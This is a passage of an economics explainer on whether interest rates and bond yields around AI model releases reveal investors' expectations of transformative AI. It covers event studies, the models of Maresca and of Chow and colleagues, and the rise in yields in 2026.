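Chow and colleagues accept both points in theory, but reply that the status argument holds fully only if people care about nothing but their relative position. They add that neither argument affects the unaligned case, since people would not be alive to buy new products or compare themselves with their neighbours. The survey evidence also supports them a little, because past growth brought new products and plenty of competition for status, and rates still tended to be higher when forecasters expected more growth. But new products could make up a larger share of growth from AI than they did of past growth.

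### Traders who can't profit from being right

The efficient market hypothesis relies on traders correcting wrong prices because they make money by doing so. Traders who expect extinction can bet that rates will rise but can't spend the winnings afterwards, and those who expect enormous wealth for everyone would collect when the money matters least to them.

Chow and colleagues reply that the bet pays off when other investors change their minds, which could happen years before the AI arrives. A 30-year inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment at the end loses about 44% of its value if its yield rises from 1.6% to 3.6%, and a trader who bet against it gains that much. They also suggest borrowing at the low rate and spending the money now, which doesn't require anyone else to change their mind.

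Neither strategy is easy. The trader may have to wait for years, paying to keep the bet open and losing money whenever yields fall. Few people can borrow for 30 years at the government's rate. A minority of investors could therefore be right about AI without moving the bond market much. This makes it less safe to treat low rates as the best available forecast, although they still show what the investors who set the price believed.

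### Who gets rich

If AI enriches only a few people, everyone else may keep saving. Chow and colleagues answer that rich investors have more influence on asset prices, so their wish to spend sooner would dominate. They also argue that growth of 30% a year could hardly happen without benefits across the whole economy.

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built two models in which the distribution of wealth matters a great deal, and they give opposite results. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that AI takes over all human work and that the wages go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of the AI labor depends on how much capital it owns when AI arrives. A household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labor in the main version of the model and 21% more in a more extreme version.

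Households therefore race to build up capital before that day. Because all of them save more, none gets ahead, and the extra capital lowers the return on capital. Interest rates still rise, because a household that buys a bond instead of capital gives up part of its claim on future wages and demands a high interest rate to compensate. One-year rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the race.

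This result depends on the assumption that bonds give households no claim on AI labor. If bonds gave the same claim as capital does, lenders would not need to be compensated for giving it up, and the extra saving would push interest rates down too. The model also fixes the total amount of AI labor, so one household can gain only if another loses. In reality, savings could pay for more data centers and increase the total.

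In Maresca's second model, people who live on their wages and own no shares fear losing their income, so they save as much as they can in safe assets. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate is close to zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. This is the survivable disaster from the one-year example, except that it happens to most people while the economy booms. A Blockworks newsletter quotes Maresca telling readers that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". That range runs from about 0% to 16%, so anyone who infers AI expectations from interest rates has to make assumptions about who will own the AI and who buys the bonds.

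### Is this reasoning from a price change?

Sumner's maxim is about inferring a cause from a price change. Chow and colleagues start from the level of a price and state the model that connects it to people's beliefs, so critics can point to any assumption they think is wrong. This is a legitimate way to use a price, but it works much better when rates are low than when they are high.

In the simple Ramsey rule, fast growth and a risk of extinction both add to the rate, and nothing subtracts from it. A low rate therefore counts against both, unless something else is holding it down, such as fear of unemployment or forces unrelated to AI. Rachel (2025), in *What next for r∗?*, estimates that changes in the supply of and demand for capital lowered the natural rate of interest (the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed) in advanced economies by about five points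 over half a century. Downward pressure of that size could mask a 50% chance of extinction within 30 years, which adds only 2.4 points to the 30-year rate in the example above, but not a widespread belief that growth of 30% a year was about to begin.

High rates are harder to interpret because many things can cause them, including government borrowing and an ordinary investment boom. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that many estimates of America's natural rate have risen by about a percentage point since 2020, but they could not trace most of that rise to fiscal, AI, or monetary news. Even if AI were clearly responsible for a high rate, the rate alone would not show whether investors expected AI to make them rich or to kill them.

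The amount people save can help here, as quantity does in the market for oil. If fear of AI were making people save, and so hiding other investors' optimism, the saving rate should be high. Horwich reports in his Minneapolis Fed article that Americans' saving rate was near a historic low in 2026, which counts against that explanation, at least for American households. Chow and colleagues would expect low saving if people foresaw transformative AI, but Horwich sees no sign that households are preparing for a richer future. He thinks AI is affecting their spending through the stock market, because people whose shares have gone up feel able to spend more.

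## What moved bond yields: AI model releases and the rise of 2026

To isolate AI's effect on interest rates, the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi ran an event study of bond yields around AI model releases. A 20-year government bond has no direct connection with AI, so if its price reacts to AI news, investors probably think AI could affect the whole economy.

In the July 2026 version of their study, Andrews and Farboodi looked at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured how yields changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after, then repeated this with 30 days on each side. The windows start before the release because outsiders sometimes see a model early. The testing group METR, for example, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

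Yields on both ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS fell around the releases. At some maturities they fell by more than 10 basis points on average, and they were still lower six weeks later. The decline typically began 10 to 15 trading days before a release.

Many other things moved the bond market in those years, so Andrews and Farboodi checked whether chance could explain the pattern. They drew 5,000 sets of random placebo dates, with the same number of dates in each year, and repeated the calculation for each set. In another test, they kept the real release dates but shifted the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a change at least as extreme as the real one if releases had no effect on yields. The p-values below are corrected for testing many bonds.

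They also divided the releases using Metaculus, a site where users forecast future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13.

| Releases | Days on each side | p-value, random dates | p-value, shifted yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 with earlier forecasts | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
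| 17 with earlier forecasts | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 with later forecasts | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 with later forecasts | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

Economists usually want a p-value below 0.05. Across all 30 releases, only one of the four results meets that threshold, and neither of the 30-day results is close to it. The evidence is much stronger for the 17 releases that made forecasters expect AI sooner.

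Yields fell on good news about AI progress but, oddly, didn't rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the 13 "bad" releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, the probability rose slightly on average around those releases too.

Andrews and Farboodi's September 2025 version was simpler. It covered 15 releases from 2023 and 2024, included DeepSeek among the companies, and emphasized the median change in yields. The implied change in investors' beliefs per release was about twice as large as in the newer version.

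### Reasons for doubt

The windows overlap heavily. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, but the whole period contains only about 800, so a typical day belongs to more than two windows. Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, which leaves hardly any days outside the windows that year for comparison. The statistical method can separate the effects of overlapping releases only by assuming that each release affects yields in the same way.

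Another problem with the long windows, according to Christensen and Rudebusch, is that they let in unrelated economic news. Christensen and Rudebusch used three-day windows and still found that yields fell. Across 26 release dates up to September 2025, the 10-year TIPS yield fell by an average of 1.3 basis points a day inside the windows and rose by 0.2 a day outside them. This makes the earlier result more believable, although the new evidence comes from mostly the same releases and is only marginally significant.

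In such a small sample, a single coincidence could also affect the result. GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Andrews and Farboodi repeated their analysis, leaving out each possible combination of one, two or three release dates in turn. Yields still fell around the releases with earlier forecasts, but leaving out certain pairs or trios made the result statistically insignificant.

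### What the fall could mean

Under the Ramsey rule, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth or think extinction is less likely. Andrews and Farboodi estimate these changes with a simple model in which everyone shares the economy's risks equally. In their model, the average release lowered the growth investors expected by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance they assigned to an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that savings no longer matter) by 0.098 points, or did some of both.

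Both readings are hard to believe once the effects of the releases are added up. Under the first, thirty releases would have cut expected growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, even though American growth is normally around 2% and most of the releases were good news about AI. Under the second, they would have cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.9 points. Investors would have had to put that chance at 2.9% a year or more to begin with, or almost 60% over 30 years, which is hard to reconcile with a 30-year real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022.

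Another test suggests that changes in extinction risk don't fully explain the moves in yields. After extinction, TIPS and ordinary Treasury bonds would be equally worthless, so a change in that risk should move both prices by the same proportion. But around model releases, long-dated ordinary bonds gained more than TIPS. Investors may also have been expecting lower inflation.

Under the other explanations, investors may have become more optimistic about growth. One is Maresca's second model, in which workers who fear for their wages buy safe bonds while shareholders get rich. PIMCO, a large bond investor, gives a similar account in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*

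This explanation fits the direction of the change but not its size. The abstract on Marginal Revolution describes the effect on yields as "negative and muted for all maturities", whereas the event study found large declines. Americans' low saving rate doesn't support the explanation either.

Ricardo Caballero, an economist at MIT, has proposed that AI makes wealthy people wealthier, and that they save a larger share of what they have. Their extra savings push interest rates down, which helps keep share prices and AI investment high. If this were happening around releases, share prices should have jumped, but Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved much more around releases than around random dates. Horwich's observation that people spend more when their shares go up is also some evidence against Caballero's proposal.

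Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that AI makes government debt safer. Faster growth brings in much more tax but adds little to spending. According to the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, if productivity grows 0.1 points a year more slowly for a decade, revenue falls by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. The three economists estimate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would lower Treasury yields by about 70 basis points. (Another passage in the same post implies 101.)

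This account requires only a small change in investors' beliefs, which is a big advantage. Kung and his colleagues found that the 10-year yield fell by 9 basis points over 15 days around a model release. By their figures, an extra hundredth of a percentage point of growth would produce that fall.

The evidence on government risk is mixed. The price of insurance against an American default changed little around releases, and corporate bond yields fell along with Treasury yields, which one wouldn't expect if only the government had become safer. But Christensen and Rudebusch's estimates are consistent with some fall in government risk. Christensen and Rudebusch separate the real interest rates investors expect from the extra return investors want for holding long bonds. In their AI windows, the real yield for the period five to ten years ahead fell by a total of about 63 basis points, but expected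 rates fell by only 23 to 35. Much of the rest could be a lower premium for risk, including the risk of government debt.

### Open-weight models

Nearly all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's study are closed, meaning that customers can use them only through the company that made them, while anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) studied 24 closed releases and 23 open-weight ones and found that the 30-year Treasury yield fell by 13 to 18 basis points around the closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around the open-weight ones. Taken together, the releases had an effect of roughly zero.

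This is a problem for any explanation based on AI progress alone, because open and closed models use much the same technology. It is especially a problem for the explanation that AI makes government debt safer, because open models should also raise growth and tax revenue, so yields should fall when they are released.

The result makes more sense if investors care about who benefits. A closed model may mainly enrich its owners, who save much of what they gain. An open model lets many more companies build their own AI products, and they may borrow to do so. Björkegren mentions this possibility but has no direct evidence for it.

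The pattern in closed models may also be partly luck. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, although Andrews and Farboodi's evidence is strongest for that comparison. The increase around open releases is also uncertain, since it is hard to distinguish from the general trend in several of the tests.

### The rise of 2026

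Yields have risen a lot since ChatGPT appeared, however they moved around model releases. The latest figures come from the Chinese financial news service Yicai (2026), in *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落*.

| Bond | End of 2022 | 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-year Treasury | 3.9% | 5.07% |
| 30-year Treasury | 4.0% | 5.42% |
| 10-year TIPS | 1.6% | 2.93% |
| 30-year TIPS | 1.6% | 3.31% |

Most of the increase in the 10-year yield came in 2026. Ordinary 10-year and 30-year bonds yielded about 4.2% and 4.8% at the end of 2025. The 10-year TIPS yield averaged 2.04% in May 2026 and 2.64% in September, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). It reached 2.93% in December.

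The bet against long-term bonds that Chow and colleagues described has therefore done well so far, but it pays the same whether AI or something else pushed yields up.

Higher expected inflation is the easiest cause to check, and it can't explain the rise. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Yield Hits 5.07% as Nvidia Gains Fade After Hours* (2026) reports that oil had reached almost $96 a barrel and that traders expected at least three Fed rate increases by the end of 2027, but the 10-year TIPS spread was only 2.1 points in December, slightly less than at the end of 2022.

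The Fed could still raise real rates by fighting inflation, and the two-year TIPS yield was high, at 2.8%. But the two-year and 10-year yields together imply an average real rate of almost 3% in years three through ten, when the Fed's current decisions should matter much less.

That leaves explanations in which people want to borrow more or save less. Fed governor Michael Barr expects AI to cause both, as companies invest in it and households spend in anticipation of higher wages. He has modestly raised his estimate of the long-run interest rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Fed, calls AI "structurally disinflationary" and thinks it will allow lower rates. Others point to government debt or the debts of companies building data centers.

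The economist Robin Brooks attributes the rise in yields to government borrowing in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026), which compares how much each part of the American economy saves and invests. In the technology boom around 2000, companies outside finance invested so much that they went from net savers to net borrowers. In the first quarter of 2026 they were still net savers, while the government was borrowing heavily. Net saving is a sensible measure because it also reflects data center spending that companies fund from profits, which requires no borrowing but leaves them with less money to lend to others.

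Brooks's figures end in March, so they miss the rise of about 0.9 points in the 10-year TIPS yield between May and December. AI investment was growing quickly in the meantime. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were forecast to spend roughly twice that in 2026. The increase would equal about a fifth of the 2025 federal deficit. Horwich noted in August that lower housing investment offset some of it.

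A large deficit can explain why yields are high, but it can explain why they rose in 2026 only if something about it changed. Christensen and Rudebusch's estimates imply that the 10-year yield goes up by about 3 basis points when projected government debt rises by 1% of GDP. At that rate, projected debt would have to rise by 30% of GDP to push the yield up by 0.9 percentage points. Brooks could reply that investors have become more worried about existing debt. That may be right, but borrowing figures can't confirm it.

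Yields have also risen in much of the rich world, including countries that are building few data centers. This fits Brooks's view, since many of those governments have large debts too. But AI could still be a cause, because American companies can raise interest rates abroad by borrowing from foreign savers.

### The week AI shares fell

In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) treated the share sell-off of early November 2026 as a "natural experiment". If AI investment had been pushing up long-term yields, they should have fallen once investors began to worry that new rules would slow data center construction. Brooks found that they had not, and concluded that deficits were responsible for the rise.

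Brooks's evidence is the 10-year yield starting ten years from now, which he calculates from the yields on existing bonds. For example, if a 10-year bond yields 5% and a 20-year bond yields 5.3%, investors are getting about 5.6% a year for the second decade. The yield he calculates held steady during the sell-off, but his own chart shows that two-year and 10-year yields fell.

Some of those falls were fairly large. 24/7 Wall St.'s *2-Year Treasury Yield Drops 12 Basis Points to 4.46% After Jobs Data* (2026) attributes the drop in its title to the employment report of Friday 6 November. That looks like a mistake, because Brooks says the two-year yield rose by five basis points after the report. The drop probably came on Thursday, the worst day for AI shares. The seven-year TIPS yield also fell that day, from 2.51% to 2.46%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities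 at 7-Year Constant Maturity* (2026).

So AI's troubles seem to have lowered yields, but not the very long-term ones that Brooks cares about. Data center spending over the next few years should mainly affect interest rates in those years, so a steady yield for the late 2030s and early 2040s is weak evidence about that spending. It does suggest that the spending isn't what raised very long-term yields.

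Other causes could also have hidden an effect by offsetting it. Employers had added 165,000 jobs in October, compared with the 70,000 forecasters expected, and strong employment tends to raise yields. The midterm elections had just changed the outlook for taxes and spending. If Kung, Lustig and Paron are right, bad news for AI makes government debt riskier, which would push long-term yields up while lower AI investment pulled them down.

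A similar puzzle came up on 2 December, when share futures sank overnight but bonds hardly moved. Mortgage News Daily's *Ultimately Uneventful But Some Signs of Nervousness* (2026) says that, given their recent relationship, falling shares would normally have helped bonds. It suggests that traders may have feared Japan would sell Treasury bonds to support the yen. This could be true, but anyone can save a theory by supposing that something offset the effect it predicted. The November jobs report is a better candidate for an offset because its size and timing are known, and Brooks measured how the two-year yield responded to it.

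Even if nothing was hiding an AI effect, the experiment wouldn't show that deficits were the cause. Very long-term yields would also have stayed the same if they were high because of a worldwide shortage of savings, or for any other reason unrelated to AI.

### Do the two patterns conflict?

Yields fell around model releases and then rose sharply in 2026, but the two findings are compatible. None of the event studies includes a release from 2026, and the same contrast existed before then. Christensen and Rudebusch's estimates of the long-run real rate rose by an average of 116 basis points from their lows in 2020 and 2021 to September 2025. The estimates fell by 28 basis points in the AI windows, so the increase happened on other days.

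AI could be responsible for some of both. A new model gives investors news about what AI can do and who might profit from it, and they may respond by buying bonds. Data center spending affects the bond market separately, through company results, construction plans and new debt. An event study built on release dates would miss most of that effect, even if the spending raised yields a lot.
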